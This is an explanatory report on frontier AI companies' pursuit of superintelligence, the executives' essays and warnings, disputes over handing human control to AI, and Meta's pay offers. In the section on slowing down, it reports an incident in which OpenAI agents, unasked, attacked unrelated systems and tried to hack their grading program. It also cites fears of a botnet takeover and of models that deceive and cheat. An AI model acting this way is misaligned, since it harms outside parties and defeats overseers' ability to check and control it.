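# AI companies' open pursuit of superintelligence and public unease about AI

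## Superintelligence and the question of who alarmed the public

Superintelligence means artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. From 2025, the leading AI companies said openly that they were building it. They offered researchers pay of up to nine figures and planned computing projects costing hundreds of billions of dollars or more. "Frontier companies" are the firms that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

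Many people were uneasy about AI in the same years. By September 2026, Axios columnists VandeHei and Allen (2026) were describing AI in *We're living in an AI twilight zone* as a technology that underwhelmed people in daily use and was "terrifying in its trajectory". One explanation is that campaigners and researchers caused this unease by warning for years that AI could kill everyone. Another is that the companies caused it by announcing that they planned to build something smarter than any human, then spending on a scale that suggested they were serious. Which alarmed people more is an empirical question, but a hard one to answer, partly because executives have often promised superintelligence and warned of its dangers at the same time.

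### The words and where they came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks, is a lower bar than superintelligence, but definitions vary. OpenAI's February 2023 post *Planning for AGI and beyond* defines AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", which goes beyond matching them. In the New York Times article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, Roose (2023) wrote that AGI could "match or exceed human-level performance at a wide variety of tasks". El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?*, defined AGI as AI that can do any cognitive task a human can, and complained that writers often use AGI and superintelligence interchangeably. This makes public opinion harder to study, because two people who tell a pollster that superintelligence worries them may be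 thinking of very different machines.

The idea of superintelligence predates the AI industry. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1959) described a machine good enough to design a better machine, which could design a better one still, until an "explosion" handed all of science and technology to machines. He thought this might lead to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, the explosion follows from the definition, if such a machine is possible.

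The word "superintelligence" was in use before it was applied to Good's idea. *Superintelligence* (Nerlich, 2024) traces it to 1822, when it referred to the mind of God, and finds its first appearance in English-language news in a 1977 review of a science-fiction novel. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word its modern technical sense. His *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. The definition leaves open what the intellect would run on and whether it would be conscious, but it excludes companies and the scientific community, which can do things no individual can but are not intellects and do many things worse than a single person.

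Bostrom's 2014 book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, became an unlikely best-seller and brought the word "superintelligence" to a general readership. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) summarised its argument that true AI might pose a greater danger than any earlier technology, including nuclear weapons. So the word first reached a wide public as part of a warning, and at least one future AI builder got it from Bostrom's book. Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI later in 2015, recommended the book in a blog post that year, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, and called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

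OpenAI's leaders were using the word "superintelligence" in public well before 2025. In the February 2023 post, they called the transition to a world with superintelligence perhaps the most important project in human history, and both hopeful and scary. In May, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Altman and his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, described systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". They did not define the term beyond that, as The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* pointed out at the time. In July, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team to work out how to control such systems, with a fifth of the computing power the company had secured so far and a four-year deadline. OpenAI explained in a footnote that it used "superintelligence" rather than "AGI" "to stress a much higher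 capability level".

After leaving OpenAI, Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. in June 2024 with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, formerly of Apple (Hetzner, 2024). That September, Altman wrote of superintelligence arriving within "a few thousand days". Companies were therefore already talking about superintelligence before 2025, but the number doing so, how prominently they did it, and who was listening could have changed that year.

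### Three kinds of speech

Three kinds of public speech about superintelligence matter here, and evidence about one often turns up in arguments about another.

- A statement of ambition is a company or executive saying that it intends to build superintelligence, or promising what it will bring. The founders of Safe Superintelligence wrote that their company had "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", and that they planned to advance its capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead.
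- An industry warning is a company leader or employee saying that the technology could cause grave harm. In the Superalignment post, Sutskever and his co-author Jan Leike wrote that superintelligence "could lead to the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction", and that nobody yet had a way to control it.
- An advocate's warning comes from a campaigner, researcher or author who does not work for a frontier company. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave theirs in the title of their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

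Leaders of AI companies have themselves warned the public about AI. On 30 May 2023, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, whose signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, including Altman, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis and Anthropic head Dario Amodei. Meta's leaders did not sign, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Roose remarked on the "unusual position" of executives who called for tighter regulation of a technology that many of them were racing to build. Dan Hendrycks, who ran the center, told him the letter was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such worries only in private.

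Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the 22-word statement as industry figures, while Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and university professor, signed it as an advocate. Geoffrey Hinton had only just moved from the first group to the second, having quit Google that month in order, he said, to speak more freely. An outside nonprofit organised the statement and sent it to Hinton and a few other prominent experts before it reached staff at the companies. Someone who remembers only that "the AI people said it might kill us" cannot tell whether the warning came from the industry or from advocates.

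Some texts contain both a promise and a warning. In *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever named existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or its whole future, and proposed an international inspectorate modelled on the one for nuclear energy. They also gave two reasons to build superintelligence. They believed it would lead to a much better world, with "astonishing" economic growth, and that trying to stop it would be risky and difficult, since that would take something like global surveillance and might still fail. A reader could come away excited, frightened or resentful at having no say.

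Readers disagreed about the February 2023 post. VentureBeat's *Am I the only one who found Open AI's latest blog post* quoted one person who thanked Altman for the reassurance, but its headline called the post "problematic". The blogger Scott Alexander, in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, compared it to a fine statement on climate change from ExxonMobil, full of promises to do whatever environmentalists want once the danger becomes real. His point was that the cautious words were welcome, but OpenAI was still developing the technology that posed the danger.

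By autumn 2026 the categories had blurred further, as Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk were now backing calls to slow AI down, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) noted in *The men building AI want us to fear it*. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argued that a warning of extinction can advertise the product's power, which would make it a disguised statement of ambition. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replied that the leaders had given the same warnings before they had companies to promote, and Altman's 2015 post fits that description. But a warning can sell software or terrify people whether or not the speaker is sincere.

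The popular version of the claim that the AI industry frightened people is mostly about its warnings. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* cites the 2023 statement and several of Altman's grimmer remarks, such as "lights out for all of us". *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety* (Gardels, 2026) is also about admissions of danger, as its title indicates. Both may be right, in which case company leaders did alarm the public, but by agreeing with the advocates. That would leave open whether the pursuit of superintelligence itself frightened anyone.

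### Four meanings of unease

"Unease" can refer to at least four attitudes, and a person can hold any of them without the rest.

General concern about AI is the broadest. It takes in jobs, schools, misinformation and electricity bills, and needs no opinion about superintelligence.

Fear of extinction is much narrower, and surveys do not always isolate it. The center's 2023 press release cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said AI threatened humanity's future, but a respondent could agree with that while thinking of mass unemployment. The poll also indicates that most Americans were already worried two years before the companies' big announcements.

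People can distrust AI companies while completely disbelieving that AI will cause an apocalypse. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objected that the choice between doom and redemption draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, said the industry itself had imposed the extinction story. A survey question about extinction would not detect either writer’s unease about the companies. Critics like these may well have alarmed people too, though their writing falls outside the three kinds of speech.

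People who fear AI do not necessarily support restricting it. In March 2023 more than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the largest models. Altman criticised the letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause" (Fortune, 2023). Two months later he signed the extinction statement, which put the risk of extinction from AI on a par with nuclear war. The statement did not mention a pause or any other measure. Hendrycks said he had deliberately left out a list of interventions because it would dilute the message. Altman did not stop developing AI, though he favoured some rules, including government licences for makers of the most advanced models.

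### What would count as evidence

Suppose someone claims that the companies' ambitions alarmed people more than the advocates did. Four sorts of evidence would bear on it.

The companies' statements can only have alarmed people who encountered them. The founders of Safe Superintelligence wrote their page largely to recruit engineers, and few voters will have read it. For the claim to hold, the companies' ambitions must have reached ordinary people through news, advertising, politics or conversation, and probably reached more of them than the advocates' warnings did.

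It is hard to tell from timing whether the companies or the advocates alarmed the public, because the companies began to speak more boldly in the same year that advocates were in the news. Yudkowsky and Soares published their book in September 2025, and it reached the best-seller list within weeks. Chatbots were also spreading through offices and schools at the time.

People can also explain why they are uneasy. A respondent who says, unprompted, "they're trying to build something smarter than us" is citing the companies' ambition, while one who says "the experts think it could kill us" is citing a warning, though it may have come from the industry.

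The most direct evidence would come from an experiment that randomly assigns people to read a company's statement of ambition, an advocate's warning, or something unrelated, and then measures all four kinds of unease. Because assignment is random, a large enough difference between the groups must come from the text. But the company's statement and the advocate's warning differ in both speaker and message, so either could explain a gap between those two groups. Adding a group that reads an industry warning would solve much of this problem, because it pairs the company speaker with the frightening message.

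Even a clean result would not settle the question, because a message's total effect depends on how many people it reaches as well as how strongly it affects them. Suppose an advocate's warning reaches a million people and alarms 10% of them, while a company's boast reaches ten million and alarms 2%. The warning is more likely to alarm any given listener, but the boast alarms 200,000 people to the warning's 100,000, so either could be said to have "alarmed people more". Each message may also depend on the other for its effect. Talk of building superintelligence might sound like ordinary bragging to someone who has never heard that it could be dangerous, and the danger might sound like science fiction until a rich company announces a plan to build it.

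The available evidence comes in several forms, each with its own limits:

- A repeated survey, which asks comparable samples the same question at different dates, can show whether unease rose and roughly when, but not what raised it.
- A one-off survey can show how many people held a view at the time, but not whether the number was rising.
- A survey question about reasons can show what people believe moved them, which may differ from what did.
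- A count of how often the word appears in news or speeches can show how far a message might have travelled, but not who took it in or minded.
- A dial test, in which members of a focus group turn a dial to register approval or disapproval as they listen, can show which phrases repel them in the moment, but not whether the feeling lasts or whether the wider public shares it.
- A randomised experiment can show that one message alarms its readers more than another, but not how often people meet either message in ordinary life.
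- A politician's decision to quote a company's words can show that a professional persuader expects them to work, but not that they did.

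## What the companies said they were building

The chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic published signed essays about their aims between January 2025 and November 2026. The essays are the best record of what these companies told the public because they give the executives' statements in full, not as summarized by reporters or critics. They also show the message changing. In June 2025 Altman wrote that people were about to find out how far beyond human intelligence machines could go, and in November 2026 he asked for a limit on how far they go.

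### From AGI to superintelligence

Altman began 2025 with *Reflections*, a blog post marking the second anniversary of ChatGPT. He wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI", as the company had traditionally understood the term. VentureBeat (2025) counted this among the post's "eye-popping statements" and noted that he gave no date. The claim was also vague, because OpenAI had two definitions of AGI. Time gave the historical one, a system that outperforms humans "at most economically valuable work", while VentureBeat used the other, systems generally smarter than humans. A company could plausibly know how to build the first kind of system but not the second.

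Altman then wrote that OpenAI was starting to turn its aim "beyond that, to superintelligence in the true sense of the word". He said the company loved its current products but was "here for the glorious future", in which superintelligent tools would speed up science and greatly increase prosperity. He thought the first AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, might "join the workforce" that year. OpenAI's leaders had written about superintelligence in 2023 mostly as something to govern and control, but Altman now described it as the company's next goal.

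### "The Gentle Singularity"

Five months later, on 10 June, Altman (2025) published *The Gentle Singularity*, the fullest statement of ambition of the period. The singularity is a hypothetical point after which technology changes too fast for people to foresee what comes next. Altman began, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, beyond which nothing can return, and "takeoff" is the stage at which AI speeds up its own improvement. Altman was telling readers that the process had begun and that nobody could reverse it.

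Altman's evidence was much less dramatic than his opening line. Scientists had told OpenAI that AI made them two or three times as productive, and AI researchers could use the same tools to build better AI. If they managed to fit a decade's research into a year, progress would accelerate. Altman called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and conceded that it differed from an AI system rewriting its own code with no human involved. He also described two other feedback loops. Revenue from AI was paying for more computing infrastructure, and robots might one day build other robots and chip factories. On this account, a takeoff required only that people were using AI to improve AI, which was true in 2025.

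Altman wrote that agents able to do "real cognitive work" had already arrived in 2025. Systems that could work out new insights would likely follow in 2026, he wrote, and robots able to do tasks in the real world might come in 2027. He predicted that one person would get far more done in 2030 than in 2020, and that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" during the 2030s. After that he was openly speculating, for example that people might solve high-energy physics one year and begin colonising space the next.

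The 2026 forecast came true in November, when an AI system proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Landymore (2026) wrote in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that the result had thrown the mathematical world into disarray. By then the public had some reason to treat a company's talk of superintelligence as a forecast.

Altman also tentatively proposed a plan with two steps. The first is to solve the alignment problem, meaning that developers can "robustly guarantee" that AI systems learn and act towards what people collectively want over the long term. His example of misaligned AI was the social media feed, which keeps people scrolling by exploiting their short-term preferences at the expense of their long-term ones. The second step is to make superintelligence cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with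 any person, company, or country". Users would have a lot of freedom within broad limits that society sets. He expected some things to "go really wrong" and people to learn and adapt.

The order of the steps matters because giving everyone an unaligned superintelligence would also spread the danger. But Altman did not explain how anyone would know the first step was complete, or what OpenAI would do if it could build superintelligence before then. In 2023 the company had at least set itself a four-year deadline for working out how to control such a system.

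Near the end he wrote that "before anything else, we are a superintelligence research company". By his count, hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT every day, and most of them presumably thought of OpenAI as the company that made it. He also wrote that the whole industry was "building a brain for the world".

Much of the essay is reassuring. He predicted that in the 2030s people would still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. Living through the singularity would probably feel "impressive but manageable", and many people would choose to live much as they did before. The essay briefly mentions downsides, including "whole classes of jobs going away", but he expected growing wealth to make these easier to handle.

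Critics noticed the tone at once. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thanked Altman for sharing his views but accused him of trying to convince readers that everything would be fine, when Mowshowitz believed that by default it would not be. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, in the newsletter Faster, Please!, was kinder but also treated the essay as an attempt to persuade, starting with a title that made superintelligence sound "manageable and even mundane". Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) summed up Altman's thesis as "AI is all upside". That summary is unfair, since the essay predicts the loss of whole classes of jobs, but it may be how many readers remembered it. Ars Technica put the essay's readership at nearly 600,000, which is large for a blog post but a tiny share of the public.

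### Meta and "personal superintelligence"

On 30 June 2025, Zuckerberg sent Meta's staff a memo founding Meta Superintelligence Labs. He wrote that superintelligence was "coming into sight" and put Alexandr Wang, the former head of the data company Scale AI, in charge. OpenAI had described itself as a superintelligence company in the last lines of an essay, but Meta put the word in the name of a division, so it appeared throughout news coverage of the division's hiring and the enormous pay it was offering.

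A month later, in a public letter titled *Personal Superintelligence* and dated 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves", and that the improvement was slow but undeniable. He promised everyone a personal superintelligence that would help them achieve their goals, create things, have adventures and "be a better friend to those you care about". It would know its owner deeply, he wrote, partly through devices such as glasses that pick up what the wearer sees and hears.

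Zuckerberg never defined superintelligence, and the product he described is hard to reconcile with the usual meaning, a machine that far exceeds the best humans at almost everything. Such a machine could presumably help someone be a better friend, but so could a much weaker one, so a reader might have concluded that he meant a very good assistant in a pair of glasses.

The letter was more alarming about Meta's competitors. Zuckerberg wrote that others in the industry wanted to direct superintelligence centrally to automate all valuable work, after which humanity would "live on a dole of its output". He said the rest of the decade would probably decide whether superintelligence gave individuals more power or became "a force focused on replacing large swaths of society". A reader who distrusted Meta as much as its rivals could easily have believed his warning about the industry while ignoring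 what he promised for Meta.

Zuckerberg said less about risks from Meta's own systems. He wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it made open source, meaning free for anyone to download and modify. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, thought this might mean Meta was preparing to retreat from open source, which it had long championed.

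Zuckerberg returned to the subject in August 2026, at far greater length. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, he wrote that people would be able to use superintelligence "in the next few years". The marketing trade site PPC Land counted 55 uses of "superintelligence" and 95 of "will" in its 6,542 words, but none of "advertising", the source of nearly all Meta's revenue. Zuckerberg mainly argued that safety comes from a balance of power. He wrote that courts would become unfair if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, but fairer than before if everyone had one, and he made the same argument about cybersecurity and business. PPC Land objected that he had left out the most likely case, in which most people have some access and a few have much more.

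Zuckerberg also wrote that "the most dangerous scenario" would be one in which leading labs trained powerful models and kept them for themselves, however responsible their reasons sounded. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reported that the letter came out days after a Meta model had hacked another company. Almost immediately, Anthony Aguirre, head of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, which was behind the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, warned in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Meta's path was "ultimately one of human replacement and disempowerment". Zuckerberg had said much the same about his competitors in 2025.

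### Who else took up the word

In September 2025, Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, told the company's annual cloud conference that AGI was only a starting point and that the final aim was artificial superintelligence, which could improve itself and surpass humans. In November, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, announced a superintelligence team and said it would pursue "humanist superintelligence", by which he meant advanced systems that always serve people, work within limits and often specialise in one field, such as medicine. Microsoft's use of the term left out part of its usual meaning, because a system that specialises in medicine is not superintelligent in the general sense.

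Anthropic and Google DeepMind used the word "superintelligence" less often. Google DeepMind's leaders mostly talked about AGI. At Anthropic, Amodei preferred "powerful AI", a phrase he chose in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* because he thought "AGI" had picked up too much hype and science fiction. But he defined powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and imagined millions of copies at work in a data centre, which is close to superintelligence. Counting uses of the word would therefore greatly understate Anthropic's ambition.

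On 29 September 2026, President Trump met AI executives including Amodei, Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Google's Sundar Pichai, and, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026), officially renamed AI "Super Intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that six firms had signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. After the renaming, people asked about superintelligence might reasonably have taken the word to include the AI already on their phones.

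### Warnings from the same companies

In May 2025, two weeks before Altman published "The Gentle Singularity", Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent. It was the best-known warning from the industry in this period. He said that most people had no idea this was coming and that the companies making the technology had a duty to be honest about it. LongPort, an investing platform, later reported that he repeated the forecast and predicted that AI could make the economy grow by 10 to 20 percent a year.

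Amodei's forecast of job losses could come true without superintelligence, because an AI system only as good as a junior accountant, and cheaper, would be enough. Most people already worry about jobs, so the forecast is also easier to picture than an AI takeoff. If surveys find that people became more worried about jobs after mid-2025, Amodei's warning is at least as plausible an explanation as Altman's or Zuckerberg's ambitions. But the two messages overlap, because Altman had also cheerfully predicted that whole classes of jobs would disappear.

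In August 2026, Zuckerberg wrote that he did not understand why anyone who expected AI to eliminate most jobs "would rush to build that future". He named nobody, but he seems to have had Amodei in mind, since no other executive was so publicly associated with that kind of forecast.

Amodei's warnings grew longer and broader in 2026. *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, described humanity as facing a rite of passage and set out to map the risks and begin "a battle plan to defeat them". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) highlighted his fears of attacks that might kill millions and of authoritarian governments armed with AI, a prospect he said "terrifies me". He placed AI companies in the next tier of risk because they controlled large data centres, had the most expertise and could influence tens or hundreds of millions of users. He acknowledged that this was "somewhat awkward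 to say" as the head of one. In June, *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

### A call to slow down

In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models".

The first was recursive self-improvement. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. Altman had described an early form of this with excitement in an essay 15 months earlier. Amodei wrote that it could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems, and that companies should pursue it very carefully, "if at all".

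His second reason was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Without being asked to, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm tried to hack the program grading it. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

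He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its competitors did.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law would otherwise get in the way.
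- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei insisted that pacing did not mean halting. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too simple to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Studying them would have been like "trying to study the psychology of humans by performing experiments on bacteria". By 2026 the models could deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers would learn something useful from an extra year or two of studying them. He also remained optimistic, and the same essay predicts cures for most major diseases within 5 to 10 years.

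Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk both responded favourably. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition made serious harm more likely. But Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf did not think the industry should regulate itself.

### The quarrel over who decides

By autumn 2026 executives were arguing about what people would still be in charge of once superintelligence existed. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser, discussed this in a lecture at Harvard in October. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reported his claim that the industry had largely accepted a future in which AI takes increasing control of companies and governing bodies. He said people in the industry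 did not agree that this was good, but shared "the intuition that it is inevitable". OpenAI published a version of the lecture in November as *The Silent Consensus* (Dean Ball, 2026), in which Ball noted that the views were his own.

In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) describes a conversation she had three weeks after moving to San Francisco. Someone building AI at a big company told her that rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence arrived. He said it was still "much better than what I actually fear most", which was that everyone might die. This was a single conversation with an anonymous source, though Teslo found that many people in the city saw yielding control to a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes.

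In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published on 25 November, the Axios reporter Madison Mills (2026) cited people familiar with internal discussions who said some Anthropic employees had reached a consensus that humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also pointed to an Anthropic product slide from several years earlier, made public during litigation, that described the company's vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

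Mills compared Amodei's public remarks with the anonymous accounts. In February, Amodei had told the New York Times that where lives or safety were at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. The same reasoning applies to self-driving cars. If they are statistically safer, insisting on a human driver leads to more deaths. But Amodei had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. His public remarks support the claim that he wanted AI to make some important decisions, but they do not show that he wanted it to govern. The evidence for what his employees believed comes from unnamed sources.

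His competitors were already distancing themselves from the idea. Wang wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Neither named Anthropic. Musk had recently repeated his old prediction that superintelligence would leave humans "like pet Labradors", though he also favoured using computers to enhance the human brain so people could keep an advantage.

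Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to "surrender human free will". He called letting AI govern society a terrible idea, but had mixed views on letting it finish a particular task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported that Amodei accused unnamed executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" because they repeated phrases like "human control and agency" without much changing what they built. Axios stood by its story. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reported that Suleyman, who runs AI at another competitor, agreed with Amodei's criticism of the slogans.

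Castro thought the executives might be closer in practice than they sounded, and there is evidence for her view. Altman had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a New York Times event earlier that month, and all the companies were selling products that took over more and more of people's work. But ordinary readers would have seen several of the most powerful people in AI arguing about whether humans would keep control of their own future. This worry differed from the fear of extinction because it did not require a machine to malfunction or turn hostile, and some of the people describing the handover considered it a good outcome.

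On 30 November, both companies published proposals for restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined possible legislation, including "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". He still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". As Landymore reported, Anthropic was also delaying the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, and would now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones.

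In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. They proposed measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A model that gave every correct next word a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10. Perplexity is convenient for comparing models with each other but less obviously suited to comparing them with people, which the proposed limits would require. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) observed that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check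 compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Altman and Brockman also wrote that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its future. Mowshowitz doubted that any company knew how to build it without giving up that control. In *Being Against Handoverism*, published on 4 December, Mowshowitz (2026) argued that most AI leaders had no better plan than a handover of control to AI, which they knew was deeply unpopular, and that the alternatives people had suggested were either worse or too unstable to last. The only better plan he knew of was not to build superintelligent AI at all. Altman and Brockman had said they would do that if necessary, but in the same post they called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

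## What the companies offered in pay and planned to spend on computing

In 2025 the AI companies also made news with the money they were offering and promising. Meta offered some researchers pay of nine figures or more. OpenAI discussed spending over a trillion dollars on the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run AI models. These figures are a poor guide to actual spending, because the researcher who received the largest reported offer refused it, and OpenAI later gave investors a lower target.

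### The hiring contest

Meta was trying to catch up after critics and users gave its Llama 4 model a cool reception in spring 2025, and Zuckerberg responded by rebuilding the company's AI staff. In June, Meta invested $14.3 billion in Alexandr Wang's data company, Scale AI, for a 49% stake and hired Wang, as Shibu (2025) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg Reveals Meta Superintelligence Labs, Names Who He Poached From OpenAI*. The deal valued Scale AI at about $29 billion. A year later, in *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*, the industry analysts Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026) put the word "investment" in quotation marks and described the deal as a way to poach Wang and the best people from one of his teams. But Meta also got a large stake in a real business, so the cost of hiring them was less than the full $14.3 billion.

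Zuckerberg kept a list of researchers he wanted and contacted many of them himself. He visited some at home, sometimes with homemade soup, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, a retrospective by the education company DeepLearning.AI. His memo of 30 June named eleven recruits. At least five came from OpenAI: Trapit Bansal, Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi, Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren. Gurman and Wagner (2025) had reported the hiring of the last four in *Meta taps four OpenAI researchers for Superintelligence team*. Jack Rae and Pei Sun came from Google DeepMind, and Joel Pobar from Anthropic.

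Paoli (2025) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg has a literal list of AI all-stars* that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff he felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something". Chen said OpenAI was reconsidering its pay, though he would not keep people "at the price of fairness to others". OpenAI's stock-based compensation had already grown more than fivefold in a year to $4.4 billion, more than its revenue, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, an earlier DeepLearning.AI article.

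In July, Meta hired Ruoming Pang, who had run Apple's work on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. Bloomberg put his package at about $200 million over several years, more than Apple paid anyone except its chief executive, Tim Cook. *Mark Zuckerberg is determined to build an AI superteam* (Lutz, 2025) gave the median pay of a research scientist at Meta as around $400,000 a year, which makes Pang's package equal to about 500 years of median pay.

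The largest reported offer was from Meta to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. The Wall Street Journal reported that it could have been worth up to $1.5 billion. That total assumed top bonuses and excellent returns on Meta's shares, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026). Tulloch refused the offer but joined Meta a few months later for an undisclosed amount.

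### The $100 million signing bonus

The summer's best-known pay figure came from Altman, who runs one of Meta's competitors. In mid-June, he said on *Uncapped*, his brother Jack's podcast, that Meta had made "giant offers to a lot of people on our team", including signing bonuses of $100 million and more than that in annual pay.

Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that Altman was "being dishonest" and that the market was "hot" but "not that hot". According to Wired, he also told staff that Meta had offered some new hires $100 million, but as total compensation. He said the company was filling "a small number of leadership roles" and that people hired for them commanded a premium. Wired also reported, without naming a source, that $100 million was the total first-year pay in larger deals worth as much as $300 million over four years. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman,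 called such statements false and said people had "misrepresented" the packages "all over the place".

Both executives had reasons to slant their accounts. Altman was losing staff, and a story about enormous bonuses might make the people leaving look greedy. Bosworth was talking to employees who would wonder why nobody had offered them $100 million. But they agreed that Meta had offered some people about that much, and disagreed about how many people got such offers and what form the money took. Altman is the only named source for a signing bonus of that size. Most likely, Meta offered a small number of people packages of $100 million or more, made up of salary, a smaller signing bonus and stock.

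A company pays a signing bonus up front, while an employee usually has to stay for years to collect all of a stock grant. Bloomberg reported that Meta typically tied its grants to performance and might spread them over more than the usual four years. Lutz wrote in Fortune that the stock often vested immediately, meaning the employee owned it at once. If so, a first-year package of $100 million would be hard to distinguish from a signing bonus. Bloomberg's account is probably more reliable, because Fortune used generative AI for the first draft of Lutz's article.

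The distinction may hardly have mattered to public opinion. "$100 million signing bonus" is easy to remember and repeat, and even by Bosworth's corrected account, a few people received offers of $100 million.

### What became of the recruits

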